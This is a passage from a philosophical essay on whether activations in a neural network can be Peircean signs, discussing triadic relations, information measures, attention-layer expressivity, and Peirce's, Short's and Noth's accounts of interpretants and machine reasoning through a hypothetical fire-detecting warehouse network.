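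Even if he was right about the chemistry, this would show only that pairwise forces did not make handed substances, not that handedness involves meaning. A quartz crystal is left- or right-handed whether or not anybody takes it as a sign.

His other argument is that analyzing particular relations will convince us. If A throws B away and it accidentally hits C, he says, that is "merely one dyadic relation followed by another". In giving, by contrast, A transfers a right of property, whether or not the gift moves, and rights depend on law, which depends on thought. This is convincing about giving, but giving is a legal institution, so it would involve thought on any theory of relations. Peirce told his audience to start with markedly triadic cases like this one and go on gradually to others, which he left to their own reflection.

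Peirce also connected threefold identity with signs. In the same draft, he argues that someone who sees two men at once cannot directly experience both as a man he saw before. The observer can only regard them as two manifestations of one man, and the idea of a manifestation is the idea of a sign. At most, this shows that people need signs to recognize a threefold identity.

Peirce added that, in his opinion, even degenerate triads involve something like thought, which makes the claim less useful. If he is right, a row of dominoes does too, and we can't use the claim to distinguish a unit that stands for fire from one that only covaries with it.

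### Three readings that always agree

Suppose the warehouse system makes no mistakes for a month. A log has one row per frame, with 1 for a fire, a high activation or an open valve, and 0 for no fire, a low activation or a shut valve. The only rows that appear are 000 and 111, so the relation among the three readings is {000, 111}, which is teridentity on a domain of two values. Hereth and Pöschel's theorem covers every domain with at least two elements, so this relation is irreducible.

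Yet the log is a record of a plain causal chain. Three lamps wired to one switch would produce the same two rows, and nobody would say that one lamp represents another to the third.

The relation is also easy to recover from pairs. Suppose one engineer records only the fire and the unit, and another only the unit and the valve. Each gets the pairs 00 and 11. If they match their lists on the unit's value, they get back exactly 000 and 111.

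A relation can be irreducible in Peirce's sense and still be recoverable from pairs, because the engineers keep the unit's column in the result, whereas a Peircean bond would drop it. Koshkin points to the same difference between Peirce's reductions and how database designers split a large table into smaller ones.

The logic blog Inquiry Into Inquiry therefore distinguishes two kinds of reducibility. A triad is reducible under composition if we can build it by combining monads and dyads. Dropping each column of a triad in turn gives three lists of pairs, called its projections. The triad is reducible under projection if no other triad has the same three projections. The relation {000, 111} is irreducible under composition but reducible under projection.

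Some sign relations can also be recovered from their pairs. A French–English dictionary with two entries can be written as two triples of object, sign and interpretant: (human being, *homme*, *man*) and (dwelling, *maison*, *house*). The three lists of pairs determine these triples completely. The first triple is Peirce's earliest published example of an interpretant, so a sign relation doesn't have to be irreducible under projection.

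Mistakes cause a stranger problem. In the hundred test frames from the warehouse, the unit missed five fires and gave five false alarms. If the valve always follows the unit, the log contains four kinds of row:

| Fire | Unit | Valve | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

As a set of triples, this relation is a Cartesian product, because the unit and the valve agree and the fire column can be 0 or 1 either way. It is therefore degenerate. A single missed fire and a single false alarm are enough to make an irreducible triad reducible, because a set lists each row only once, however often it occurs. Koshkin's information measure gives every row the same probability, so it falls to zero. With the real frequencies, the fire column still shares 0.53 bits of information with the other two.

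This counts against using the log as a test for signs, because a sign must be capable of being wrong, and here the errors are what make the relation degenerate. The log's first column also records whether there was a fire, when it should record what the activation presents. On a false alarm, the column contains a 0, for no fire, but if the activation is a sign that misrepresents the scene, it presents a fire on that frame too.

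### Exclusive-or

In the exclusive-or relation, the third value is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1. Its members are 000, 011, 101 and 110. The first year's presents have this form if we write Ann, Bob and the book as 0, and Dee, Cal and the pen as 1.

As with the presents, if the four rows are equally likely, no two columns share any information, but two columns together share one bit with the third.

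Exclusive-or is irreducible under projection because the second year's presents have the same three lists of pairs. Hereth and Pöschel's argument about nested monads shows that it is also irreducible under composition. Suppose the third place is the one with only monads attached. One alternative must cover 000 and another 011. Because the monads are nested, one of these alternatives also allows the other's third value, which adds 001 or 010. Neither belongs to the relation, and the same reasoning works for the other two places.

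| | Always agree | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 000, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Information shared by any two columns | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information shared by one column and the other two together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reducible under composition? | No | No |
| Reducible under projection? | Yes | No |

Exclusive-or passes both tests, so it is the better candidate for a triad that involves meaning, but it also occurs where there is nothing to interpret. Suppose two equal ripples meet at a cork floating on a pond, each arriving as a crest (0) or a trough (1). Two crests lift the cork, two troughs lower it, and a crest and a trough cancel, leaving it still. If 1 in the third column means that the cork stays still, the two ripples and the cork form an exclusive-or, but this doesn't make any of them a sign.

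The projection test has a further defect. The relation that contains all eight possible triples has the same lists of pairs as exclusive-or, so it is also irreducible under projection by the blog's definition, even though its three places are independent of one another.

### Statistics for three-way dependence

Researchers who study networks usually have samples of data and no formula for the relation, so they have to use statistics to judge whether a dependence is pairwise or three-way. James and Crutchfield (2016) showed in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* that most of the available statistics cannot distinguish the two.

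They constructed two probability distributions over three variables, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Each variable has four possible values, and each distribution has eight equally likely outcomes. The structure becomes visible if we write each value as two bits, so that *X* consists of *X*₀ and *X*₁.

In the distribution they call dyadic, *X*₀ = *Y*₁, *Y*₀ = *Z*₁ and *Z*₀ = *X*₁. Each pair of variables shares one bit, which is independent of the third variable. In the distribution they call triadic, *X*₁ = *Y*₁ = *Z*₁, while *X*₀, *Y*₀ and *Z*₀ form an exclusive-or. The triadic distribution therefore contains both relations in the table above, side by side.

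Standard information measures give identical results for the dyadic and triadic distributions. Each has a total uncertainty of 3 bits, and any two variables share 1 bit whether or not we know the third. In the triadic distribution, when we don't know the third variable, the shared bit is the one on which all three variables agree. Once we know the third, that bit contributes nothing more, and the shared bit comes from the exclusive-or, which contributed nothing before.

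James and Crutchfield surveyed more than two dozen measures, and only five separated the distributions. One of the five, the Gács–Körner common information, measures the largest variable that can be computed from *X*, from *Y* and from *Z* separately. It is 0 bits for the dyadic distribution and 1 bit for the triadic one. Another, the partial information decomposition, sorts the information two inputs provide about an output by whether it is available from either input, from only one of them, or only from both together. In the dyadic distribution, each input supplies one bit of its own, while in the triadic distribution one bit is available from either input and another only from both together. James and Crutchfield don't regard the decomposition as a general solution, because it requires deciding which variables are the inputs. That is less of a problem in a network, where the computation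 has a direction.

Koshkin's information measure is not one of the five that distinguish the two distributions, because it equals 2 bits for both. His formal test does not distinguish them either. Treated as sets of triples, both distributions are non-degenerate triads. The one that James and Crutchfield call dyadic qualifies because each of its variables takes part in two pairwise rules.

James and Crutchfield give the practical example of an experimenter who puts three probes into a cluster of neurons. Each probe touches two neurons and records which of them are active. With standard measures, the experimenter could not tell three synchronized pairs from a synchronized trio combined with a trio in an exclusive-or. Anyone who records activations that each mix several features could have the same problem. The dependence can also be spread over more variables. James and Crutchfield hide an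 exclusive-or among six variables by replacing each of its three bits with the exclusive-or of two new bits. Finding such a relation can require searching a number of groupings that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

A better statistic would help with that search. It would also detect the exclusive-or in the pond.

### Pairs and triples in attention layers

Computer scientists have studied a related question about language models, namely whether a network can compute relations among three inputs. Most language models are transformers, networks in which an operation called attention moves information between token positions. From each token's list of numbers, an attention layer computes three further lists, called a query, a key and a value. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

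*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ is the dot product of one query and one key, *d* is their length, and the sum runs over all available positions. The output at position *i* is the average of the values with these weights. Apart from the denominator, which makes the weights add up to 1, each weight depends on only two tokens.

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two tasks on a list of *N* whole numbers. In pair matching, the network must mark every number that can be added to some number in the list to give a multiple of *M*. In triple matching, it must mark every number that can be added to two others to give a multiple of *M*, with repeats allowed. If *M* is 10 and the list is 3, 7, 2, 1, the network should mark 3 and 7 in pair matching, and 7, 2 and 1 in triple matching.

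A single attention unit can do pair matching. It turns each number into an angle, so that going up by *M* means going once around a circle. The score for two numbers with angles α and β is then proportional to

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

which is largest when the numbers add up to a multiple of *M*. The right-hand side is a dot product of one list that depends only on α and another that depends only on β, which is just what attention computes.

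For triples, Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer is not enough unless its size grows almost in proportion to the list's length, *N*. Size here means the number of attention units times the query length times the number of bits of precision. In the proof, two people each hold part of the input. If a small layer could do the task, they could use it to find out whether two large sets overlap while exchanging only a few bits, which is impossible. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* that even with unlimited precision, one layer needs more attention units, longer vectors or a larger output network as *N* grows.

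These limits apply to a single layer, and language models have many. Sanford and colleagues conjectured that triple matching stays hard for deeper transformers but did not prove it. They also doubt that language often requires triple matching. A model can link a subject, a verb and an object by first finding two of them and then adding the third.

One way around the limit is to give weights to pairs of tokens, so that each weight depends on three positions. In third-order, or 2-simplicial, attention, the score for positions *i*, *j* and *k* is a sum of products of three numbers, one from each position. Sanford and colleagues showed that a single unit of this kind can do triple matching. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of triples grows as the cube of the text's length.

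Kozachinskiy and colleagues found a method that needs less computation, which they call Strassen attention. Its score is the sum of three ordinary dot products, one for *i* and *j*, one for *j* and *k*, and one for *k* and *i*. One layer can also do triple matching. Each position occurs in two of the three terms, and all three terms must use the same *i*, *j* and *k*. By Koshkin's accounting, those repetitions are threefold identities, so the sum does not reduce the triad to dyads.

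Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-attention*, showed that a chain of two terms, one for *i* and *j* and one for *j* and *k*, is enough for a different task. Given that Sam lives in Toronto and that Toronto is in Canada, a model has to work out which country Sam lives in. One layer with the chain can do this in general without growing with the input, but one layer of ordinary attention cannot. The compute the chain requires grows only as the square of the input length, as with ordinary attention. When they trained small models on the task, one ordinary layer failed to learn it, but two ordinary layers or one layer with the chain succeeded. Closing the chain into a loop, as in Strassen attention, makes exact computation require more compute under standard assumptions about computational complexity. Koshkin's positive ternarity does not distinguish the chain from the loop.

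Three-way weights do not always add much. In *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026) consider the case where the weight for *j* and *k* is the product of a weight for *j* and a separate weight for *k*. The output is then two ordinary attention outputs multiplied together, number by number. For a given *i*, the choice of *j* does not affect the choice of *k*, much as the parts of a degenerate triad do not affect each other. Das and colleagues designed a layer in which the weight on one token depends on the other. When they used it for 6 of the 24 layers in a small language model, the loss on new text fell from 2.35 to 2.32, though they tested only one model size with one random seed.

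In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) tried three-way attention at a larger scale. Their biggest model had 176 billion parameters, with 3.5 billion active for any one token, and every fourth layer used three-way attention over a limited window of tokens. Its loss on the correct answers to a set of school mathematics problems was 2.3 percent lower than that of a similar model with ordinary attention. In their smallest pair of models, with 1 billion active parameters, the three-way model's loss was 0.8 percent higher. Gains this small suggest that stacked layers of pairwise attention already do most of what three-way attention could do for such models.

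A triple-matching layer computes a relation among three numbers in its input. That relation doesn't depend on the network, since 7, 2 and 1 add up to 10 whether or not there is one. The layer's activation is separate from the three numbers and is high when they match. To be a sign of the match, the activation would have to stand in another three-place relation, with the match as its object and some further state or action as its interpretant. Results about what attention can compute don't establish whether the activation stands in that relation. A unit also doesn't need to compute a three-way relation to be a sign, just as a weathercock is a sign of the wind's direction even though it only turns with the wind.

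An activation also stands in three-place relations. The simplified fire unit's activation depends on how orange the frame is and how much it flickers, so orange, flicker and activation form a triad. If a unit computes an exclusive-or of two inputs, the triad is irreducible in both senses. But the triad consists of the activation and two of its causes. It includes nothing that the activation produces, so it has no interpretant.

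### The pin

Peirce would probably deny that the chain from the fire to the valve is a genuine triad. In *A Guess at the Riddle*, he describes a pin that fastens two things together by sticking through both. If one were destroyed, the pin would still stick through the other. The fastening therefore consists of two dyadic facts that happen to share a pin, and Peirce puts it in the same class as the date-stone that killed the genie's son. The warehouse chain seems to belong there too, because a fire would still raise the activation if somebody cut the wire to the valve, and raising the activation by hand would open the valve without a fire.

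Here "degenerate" has Peirce's sense, not the formal one. Whether a triad is degenerate in this sense depends on whether each link would hold without the other, and a list of triples doesn't contain that information. The three lamps, the sprinkler and the two-entry dictionary all have the same list of triples, apart from the names. Peirce would have to add a condition about how the triples come about, and the formal proofs would not be evidence that a particular triad meets it.

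Exclusive-or needs a different answer, because it has no pairwise links that could exist on their own. For the pond, Peirce could say that each ripple pushes the cork just as it would if the other were absent, and that the cork's stillness is only the sum of the two pushes. This would fit his view that physical forces act in pairs. But a computer chip also works by physical forces. If a triad is genuine only when such forces could not have produced it, no network contains a genuine triad, and examining activations to find one is pointless. If such forces can produce genuine triads, the pond seems to contain one, and the claim that every genuine triad involves meaning is false.

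Peirce could avoid the problem by including meaning in the definition of "genuine", but then the claim would be true by definition and would no longer help anyone find signs. His remarks on giving are more useful. A gift is more than a throw followed by a hit because a rule about property connects the giver's act to the recipient's gain. In the warehouse, the counterpart would be a valve that responds to the unit because the unit responds to fire. Training produces something like this, whether or not it amounts to the purpose that Peirce also required. It strengthened the connection from the unit to the valve because that lowered the loss on frames with fire. Somebody can still cut either link without cutting the other, as with the pin, but the link to the valve would not have become strong if the unit had never responded to fires.

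## What more did Peirce require, and what did he say of machines?

Peirce's accounts of signs include conditions that a list of triples cannot express. The interpretant must stand to the object as the sign does, and the process must serve some purpose. For concepts, the process must also finish in a habit, which is something general. Peirce worked out these conditions mostly between 1902 and 1907. He also wrote about machines several times, not always consistently.

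### The regress of interpretants

A definition from about 1902, reproduced in the lecture *The Philosophic Significance of Signification*, requires a sign to be capable of determining its interpretant "to assume the same triadic relation to its Object". The sprinkler valve's opening must therefore be a sign of the fire as well as a response to it, and must have a further interpretant that is also a sign of the fire. If the night watchman saw the wet floor and thought of fire, his thought would supply one more step, but it would need an interpretant too.

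Peirce still accepted this endless series in 1902. Jappy (2024), in *Pragmatism, logic, and manuscript R318*, quotes a definition from that year under which a sign is at least imperfect if its series of interpretants stops.

The philosopher T. L. Short's book *Peirce's Theory of Signs* (2007) traces how Peirce gave this up and distinguishes two difficulties. One concerns time. If every sign had to produce an actual interpretant, an endless series of events would already have to have taken place. Peirce called this absurd in 1903 and therefore dropped the requirement. Short adds that the change allows for misinterpretation. A weathercock's connection with the wind determines how people should read it, so a visitor who mistakes the tail for the head has misread it.

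The other difficulty remains even if the interpretants are only possible. An English reader who sees the French word *chat* and thinks "cat" has interpreted it correctly. But if understanding "cat" only means being able to produce more words, nothing in the series connects the words to cats. Short argues that Peirce was still explaining signifying by more signifying, and that he found a solution only in 1907.

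### Habit

Peirce offers that way out in R 318, a bundle of drafts for an article on pragmatism that two magazines turned down. He describes pragmatism as a method for finding the meanings of "hard words and of abstract concepts" and distinguishes three kinds of interpretant. An emotional interpretant is a feeling, usually the feeling of recognizing what a sign means. An energetic interpretant is an effort or an act. A logical interpretant is the meaning of a concept. It can be another concept, but that concept also needs a logical interpretant, so it cannot be the last logical interpretant.

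Peirce decided that the last logical interpretant is a habit. Somebody who understands "cat" is ready to do various things, such as putting the fish away or opening the back door, depending on the circumstances and on what she wants. A verbal definition only describes this readiness, and Peirce thought it inferior to the habit, which he called "the living definition". He wrote that habits come from repetition. If we often behave in some way under similar combinations of perceptions and imaginings, we tend to behave that way under similar circumstances later. In one draft he says that logical interpretants consist in changes of habit.

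A habit stops the regress because it is not a sign in the way that the concept is, so it needs no further interpretant to give the concept its meaning. Peirce says it may still be a sign in some other way. But the last interpretant no longer meets the condition of about 1902, because it is not a sign of the object and so does not stand in the same triadic relation to it. It can still be directed at the object in a looser sense, as a readiness to deal with cats is directed at cats. Short accepts this and goes further, holding that words and thoughts have objects only through purposeful action, even if that action is only possible.

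Jappy also considers two statements in the manuscript incompatible. Peirce says that no object corresponds to the logical interpretant. Jappy explains that a habit grows out of many occasions, so no single existing thing can produce it. But Peirce also defines semiosis, the action of a sign, as the cooperation of a sign, its object and its interpretant. Within a year Peirce had dropped the article and returned to classifying signs, this time allowing objects to be general. That would remove the incompatibility, but he did not make that change in the drafts.

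Not every sign needs a logical interpretant. When an infantry officer calls "Ground arms!", the object is the officer's will, and the energetic interpretant is the slamming of musket butts on the ground. Peirce says that the command works better the less the soldiers think before they act. Of his own examples, this one is the closest to the sprinkler, because the interpretant is a bodily movement. But he also says that every sign must first produce an emotional interpretant, so the soldiers have to recognize the order before they carry it out. Jappy points out that recruits learn to respond this way through drill, so the response also depends on habit.

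Peirce had already given habit a central place in a 1904 letter to Welby. He wrote that the essential function of a sign is to make inefficient relations efficient, by establishing "a habit or general rule" under which they will act on occasion rather than by setting them into action. In the warehouse, a single activation and a single opening of the valve are events. The closest thing to a general rule is how the trained weights make the network respond to any frame it might receive.

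### Efficient and final causation

Peirce took the distinction between efficient and final causes from Aristotle. An efficient cause compels a particular situation to begin changing in a particular way, whatever the result. A final cause determines what general kind of result will come about, but not how. In a text of 1902 headed *§1. Natural Classes*, he illustrates this with a man shooting at a flying eagle. The man wants to hit the bird, so he aims a little ahead of it. Final causation is at work up to that point. Once the bullet has left the rifle, only efficient causation is at work, so the bullet will not change course if the eagle swoops aside.

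For Peirce, a purpose is only the most familiar kind of final cause, so final causation doesn't require a conscious mind. Nor does it require a future event to affect the past, since the shot at the eagle may miss. Short explains the idea through natural selection. Hearts always make a rhythmic noise when they pump blood, but they are built and placed as they are because that kind of organ circulates blood, not because it makes noise. This explanation refers to a type of effect, which a list of individual mechanical causes would leave out.

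Peirce did not think a final cause could work alone. He says law without force would be "a court without a sheriff". So showing that every step in a process is a push does not rule out a final cause, because any final cause needs pushes to carry it out.

In a manuscript draft of 1906, Peirce wrote that a sign "seems to be connected with a purpose or end". He says an object has an end if it tends toward a certain kind of result in a way that does not depend on a single mechanism. This suggests a practical test, which is to block one route to the result and see whether the object gets there by another. A row of dominoes fails because the rest stay standing if we take one out. The sprinkler system also fails because the network cannot put out the fire any other way if the valve jams. The training program does better. If the engineers had disabled one hidden unit, the program would have looked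 for other weights that lowered the loss, though that may not give the trained network an end of its own.

Short argues that signs need final causation. A sign's connection with its object gives a ground for interpreting it one way rather than another, but a ground justifies something only relative to a purpose. Smoke justifies running for a bucket if one wants to save the house. Without any purpose, running for the bucket would be just another effect of the smoke, neither right nor wrong.

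This condition would exclude dominoes, though Peirce sometimes counted them as signs. *The Philosophic Significance of Signification* describes a manuscript in which he treats each falling domino as an index of what happened to the earlier dominoes, addressed to the later ones. He thought this description was no more anthropomorphic than one in terms of forces and positions, and he told his readers that they had not understood what he meant by "Sign" until they saw this. In this sense of the word, the fire unit is a sign, but so is almost anything else that passes on an effect.

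### Reasoning machines

By the 1880s, the English logician William Stanley Jevons had built a machine that drew conclusions, and Allan Marquand of Princeton had built a better one. A user pressed keys to enter premises about classes of things, and the machine displayed which combinations of classes the premises allowed. Peirce says in *Logical Machines* (1887) that such devices work on a simple principle. The builder gives the parts of the machine the same general relation that holds among the things reasoned about. If event A in the machine causes B, and B causes C, then A causes C, although nobody built that connection separately. In this respect, Peirce says, "every machine is a reasoning machine", and so is the glassware a chemist uses in an experiment.

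Peirce also lists two "inherent impotencies" of machines. The first is that they lack initiative, so they cannot find their own problems or choose between possible procedures. He mentions a simple theorem about ten lines in a plane whose proof takes 70 or 80 steps, and asks how anyone could build a machine that would find such a proof. The second is that their capacity is fixed. The machines of his day handled only four letters, whereas a person with a pencil and plenty of paper has no such limit. Neither example holds today, because computers find much longer proofs and a language model can write down intermediate steps and read them back, much as people use paper. The first point still holds in one respect, which is that a machine works on our business and not its own. Peirce did not count this as a defect, because he thought we no more want originality from a machine than a house-builder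 wants it from a journeyman.

By 1906 Peirce was applying the word "reasoning" even more widely. In the draft that connects signs with ends, he says that the machines designed for logic are the feeblest logical machines. A fast yacht solves problems in hydrodynamics that were far beyond the mathematics of his day. It solves them by sailing, since the water moves around the hull according to general laws and the yacht's speed is the answer. If a yacht can reason in this sense, calling a network a reasoning machine doesn't distinguish it from a yacht.

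In *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism*, published the same year, Peirce wrote that thought "is not necessarily connected with a brain" and appears in the work of bees and in crystals. He held that thought needs signs and that connected signs need a "quasi-mind". Two signs belong to one quasi-mind if they can jointly have a single interpretant. His example is the sheet on which a logician draws existential graphs. Every sign also needs a quasi-utterer and a quasi-interpreter, which are distinct but come together in the sign.

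The hidden layers of a network resemble that sheet in one respect: two activations can jointly determine a later one. But a logician draws on the sheet and reads from it, so being a quasi-mind in this sense does not make the sheet an interpreter in its own right. The same would be true of the network.

An undated manuscript sets a stricter standard. Peirce, in *[Reasoning and Instinct]*, imagines a machine that grinds out all the known theorems of arithmetic and asks whether it should be called a reasoning machine. He won't refuse it that name merely because it is not conscious or works differently from a mind. He thinks the word "reasoning" is useful for separating self-critical thinking from uncritical thinking. Somebody who applies a rule of arithmetic without knowing the reason for it goes "hopelessly astray" if the rule doesn't fit the case. A machine built on a fixed principle is in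 the same position, so it is not strictly a reasoning machine unless its makers have designed it to correct any defect in itself.

Peirce found this ability, in various degrees, among animals. Sheep brought to valleys where poisonous hellebore grows learn not to eat it. In 1857 the palm-swifts of Jamaica stopped living in palms after a favorite tree blew down, and captured the swallows' nests at a public building. He took such changes as evidence of self-criticism, and therefore of some reasoning. The warehouse network's defects were corrected only during training, by the training program. With its weights fixed, the network can open the valve for the same flapping tarpaulin every evening without ever changing.

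### The thermometer and the loom

Peirce's most direct remark about a device like the sprinkler is in R 318, in a passage that *The Philosophic Significance of Signification* quotes at length. He says that the mercury in a thermometer is an index of the temperature, although the air acts on it in "a purely brute and dyadic way". When a person reads the thermometer, a mental representation of the mercury produces the sign's proper effect by means of another mental sign, and this action is triadic. If somebody instead connects the thermometer directly to the heating and cooling apparatus, we ordinarily speak of "automatic regulation" rather than the action of a sign, and Peirce describes the two ideas as opposed.

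The warehouse has the same layout, with a sensor, a connection and an apparatus that acts on the room. If Peirce's remark applies, the activations there are parts of an automatic regulation and do not act as signs. Nöth (2008), in *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded*, cites a similar remark about the Jacquard loom from the same passage. The loom weaves patterns controlled by punched cards, and Peirce calls it only a quasi-sign because it does not produce an interpretant triadically.

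The thermometer argument is weaker than its conclusion. It appeals to how people speak, and many people now readily say that a control system or a network represents things. Peirce did not normally let usage decide such questions. In his 1904 letter to Welby, he compared himself to a zoologist who wants to know what "fish" ought to mean if fishes are to be one of the great classes of vertebrates.

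The manuscript also doesn't make consciousness the deciding condition, since Peirce says that his definition of semiosis does not require the interpretant to be a change in consciousness. He proposes to start by assuming that the interpretant is at least closely analogous to such a change, because we have no experience of any other case, and he hopes that a later generalization will remove any error. Elsewhere in the drafts, as Nöth notes, he mentions plants that make their living by "uttering signs, and lying signs, at that". If plants can lie, something other than human thought must separate them from the regulated heater, and purpose is the obvious candidate.

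### Short's reading: correction by the agent

Short makes purpose the deciding condition. An agent interprets a sign only by doing something purposefully, and what it does is purposeful only if the agent itself can correct it. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, including pellets, and philosophers have long argued over whether the image on a frog's retina means "fly" or only "small dark thing". Short answers that it probably means neither. The snapping has a purpose, because evolution selected it for catching flies, but frogs seem unable to correct it. If so, the passing object causes the image and the image causes the snap, but the frog does not interpret anything.

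A bear that follows an odor to find grubs is different, because it changes what it does when it finds none. Its behavior therefore interprets the odor as a sign of grubs.

The same reasoning applies to artifacts as to the frog. Short says that building something for a purpose does not make it act purposefully, so a learned rule has no advantage over a handwritten one merely because it was learned. A programmer who rewrites a faulty rule and a training program that adjusts faulty weights both correct the network from outside, as evolution corrected the frog. The trained warehouse network, with its weights fixed, is therefore in the frog's position. When it opens the valve for a tarpaulin, it malfunctions but does not misrepresent anything.

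A network that kept adjusting itself after each false alarm would be a better candidate. So would a language model that detects and corrects a mistake in its own draft, which it can do without any change to its weights. In both cases, it would still matter whether the system failed by its own aims or only by ours.

But passing the test would not make the activations signs. Short insists that the bear needs no inner representation of grubs, because the sign it interprets is the odor in the air. In his view, inner representations begin when a creature can hesitate and weigh alternatives before it acts. A sprinkler system that corrected itself might therefore interpret the light of the fire as a sign of fire, but the hidden unit would be only part of the machinery it used to do so.

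The weak point in this reading is that it depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent, which for software is partly a matter of choice. For an animal, it is fairly clear which changes the individual makes and which belong to the history of the species. The correction comes from outside if we count only the network as the agent, but the system corrects itself if we also include the loss and the training program. Short developed his criterion for organisms, and it does not settle which boundary to use.

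### Nöth's reading: a matter of degree

The German semiotician Winfried Nöth starts from Peirce's synechism, the doctrine that the world is continuous and that sharp divisions, such as the one between mind and matter, are mistakes. Nöth therefore asks to what degree machines take part in semiosis, rather than whether they do. He applies this to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Nöth says the man handles signs even though he doesn't understand the questions. The man uses a likeness when he matches a character with one of his cards, and he interprets indices when he rearranges characters according to instructions. Those signs refer only to things inside the room, just as a computer's internal signs refer only to its own states and inputs.

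Despite this, Nöth holds that a computer running a fixed program works only by efficient causation. If a technical defect makes a computer launch a missile, the computer causes deaths, but nobody calls it guilty, because it had no purpose of killing anyone. In his view, the purposes belong to the people who design and use such machines, and the processes inside the machines are "quasi-semiosis".

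Nöth makes an exception for machines that learn and correct themselves, and for robots that learn from trial and error without built-in representations. He sees "rudiments of semiosis" in them and expects that more is possible. On this reading, unlike Short's, it matters whether a unit was learned. The fire unit would rank somewhat higher on the scale than a rule an engineer typed in, but lower than a part of a system that was still learning.

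The difficulty is that Nöth requires both that a machine learn and that its input not completely determine its output. The warehouse network learned its behavior, but with fixed weights it gives the same output whenever it receives the same frame. A language model that picks its next token at random meets the second criterion, but a random number generator does not give it a purpose. Learning and self-correction seem to be what matters. Short also looks for them, though he sees a sharp boundary where Nöth sees differences of degree.

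Showing that a network works by efficient causes also doesn't establish that it lacks purposes. Peirce once remarked that his faculty of discussion was located as much in his inkstand as in a lobe of his brain, because he could not have gone on without either. Nöth takes him to mean that the neurons, like the ink, are only efficient causes of his ideas. But a brain works by efficient causes at every step, and nobody concludes that its owner has no purposes. To judge whether a network has purposes, we would need to know whether its multiplications and additions take place because of the kind of result they lead to, and a complete record of the arithmetic for one frame doesn't contain that information.

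## What inside a network could be the interpretant?

If the fire unit's activation is a sign, one of its effects has to be its interpretant. On Peirce's account, an effect counts as an interpretant only if it is directed at the fire, so we need some way to tell such an effect from one that merely follows the activation.

In 1993 the philosopher Barbara von Eckardt adopted Peirce's triad for cognitive science. As *The triadicity of representation* recounts, she analyzed representation as a relation among a vehicle (Peirce's sign), an object and an interpretation. An effect on the vehicle's user counts as an interpretation only if it brings the user into an appropriate relationship with the object. If a road sign with a picture of a deer makes a driver think of deer, that thought is an interpretation. A squint caused by the sign's glare is not, because it doesn't relate the driver to deer in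 the appropriate way.

A thought can be the interpretant of a road sign, but explaining that thought by a second thought starts a regress, because the second would need explaining too. *The triadicity of representation* ends this regress much as Peirce did in 1907, by turning to behavior. Thinking about deer changes how a driver is disposed to behave toward deer, and a state inside the driver's head could change those dispositions directly. This version of the test also works for networks, since it doesn't mention further thoughts. An activation passes if it enables the system to respond selectively to what it stands for.

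### Later layers

In 1868 Peirce wrote that a thought's meaning lies in what later thoughts may connect it with, and that the thought has no meaning at the moment somebody thinks it. *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants* quotes the passage, in which he calls this meaning "altogether something virtual". In a network, the nearest thing to a later thought is a later layer.

Suppose two later units in the warehouse network receive the fire unit's activation. One combines it with the activation of a unit that responds to people, and switches on an evacuation message. The other corrects the picture's color balance, because orange light tints everything in the frame. If the flapping tarpaulin sets off the fire unit one evening, the evacuation message is a mistake but the color correction isn't, since the light in the frame is orange. The first later unit uses the activation as a sign of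 fire and the second uses it as a sign of orange light, although both multiply the same number by a weight.

A later layer can therefore supply an interpretant, but the arithmetic doesn't determine what that interpretant is directed at. That depends on what must be true for the result to be right, and here the results are a message and a picture. The last layer also has no later layer to interpret it, so something outside the network has to.

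### Words

Suppose a pattern of activations in a language model raised the probability of "fire" after "The smoke came from the". The word "fire" stands for fire, seemingly the right object, because of the habits of English speakers. The model's output is a prediction about text, which can be right in a novel about an imaginary fire and wrong in an accurate news report that uses "blaze". The program also picks the word partly at random. If it picks "chimney", the pattern has affected the probabilities just as much without leading to any word for fire.

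Some recent work in semiotics treats a model's whole response as an interpretant. In *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025) take the prompt as the sign, the response as its interpretant, and the object as both what the user intends and what the prompt is about. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives the example of an agent who perceives smoke and produces the interpretant "There is fire!", which determines what the smoke stands for on that occasion.

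Short's bear could interpret an odor without having an inner sign of grubs, and a model could likewise interpret a prompt without any of its activations being a sign. In both cases the sign is outside the system. A good answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the activations that led to it are signs.

Generated text is a stronger candidate once the program feeds it back as input. Suppose a model that monitors the warehouse writes "There is a fire near the loading door" and then, with that sentence in its input, writes "The door is steel, so the fire should spread slowly". The second sentence is a further sign of the same fire, as Peirce's early definitions required of an interpretant. The model might then write a third sentence that corrects the first, such as "The orange object has not moved or given off smoke since noon". None of this requires a human reader. But Short's objection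 to the early Peirce applies here too. If each sentence about fire only leads to another sentence, the series does not connect any of them to fires.

### Actions

An action can supply that connection. If the model closes the loading door or calls the fire brigade, its behavior affects the fire itself. Peirce called this kind of act an energetic interpretant. The sprinkler valve also acts on the fire, but crudely, since it opens to the same extent wherever the fire is and whatever is burning. A robot that turned its hose toward the flames, and turned again when they spread, would respond much more selectively.

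Ward (2026) proposes that a directive state, one that steers what a system does, is a representation only if we can decouple it from particular behaviors. All the fire unit does is open one valve, so "fire" and "open the valve" describe its activation equally well. If the same activation closed a door in one situation, sounded an alarm in another and did nothing during a welding job, "fire" would be the better description. Peirce's habits can likewise produce different actions in different situations.

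### Weight changes

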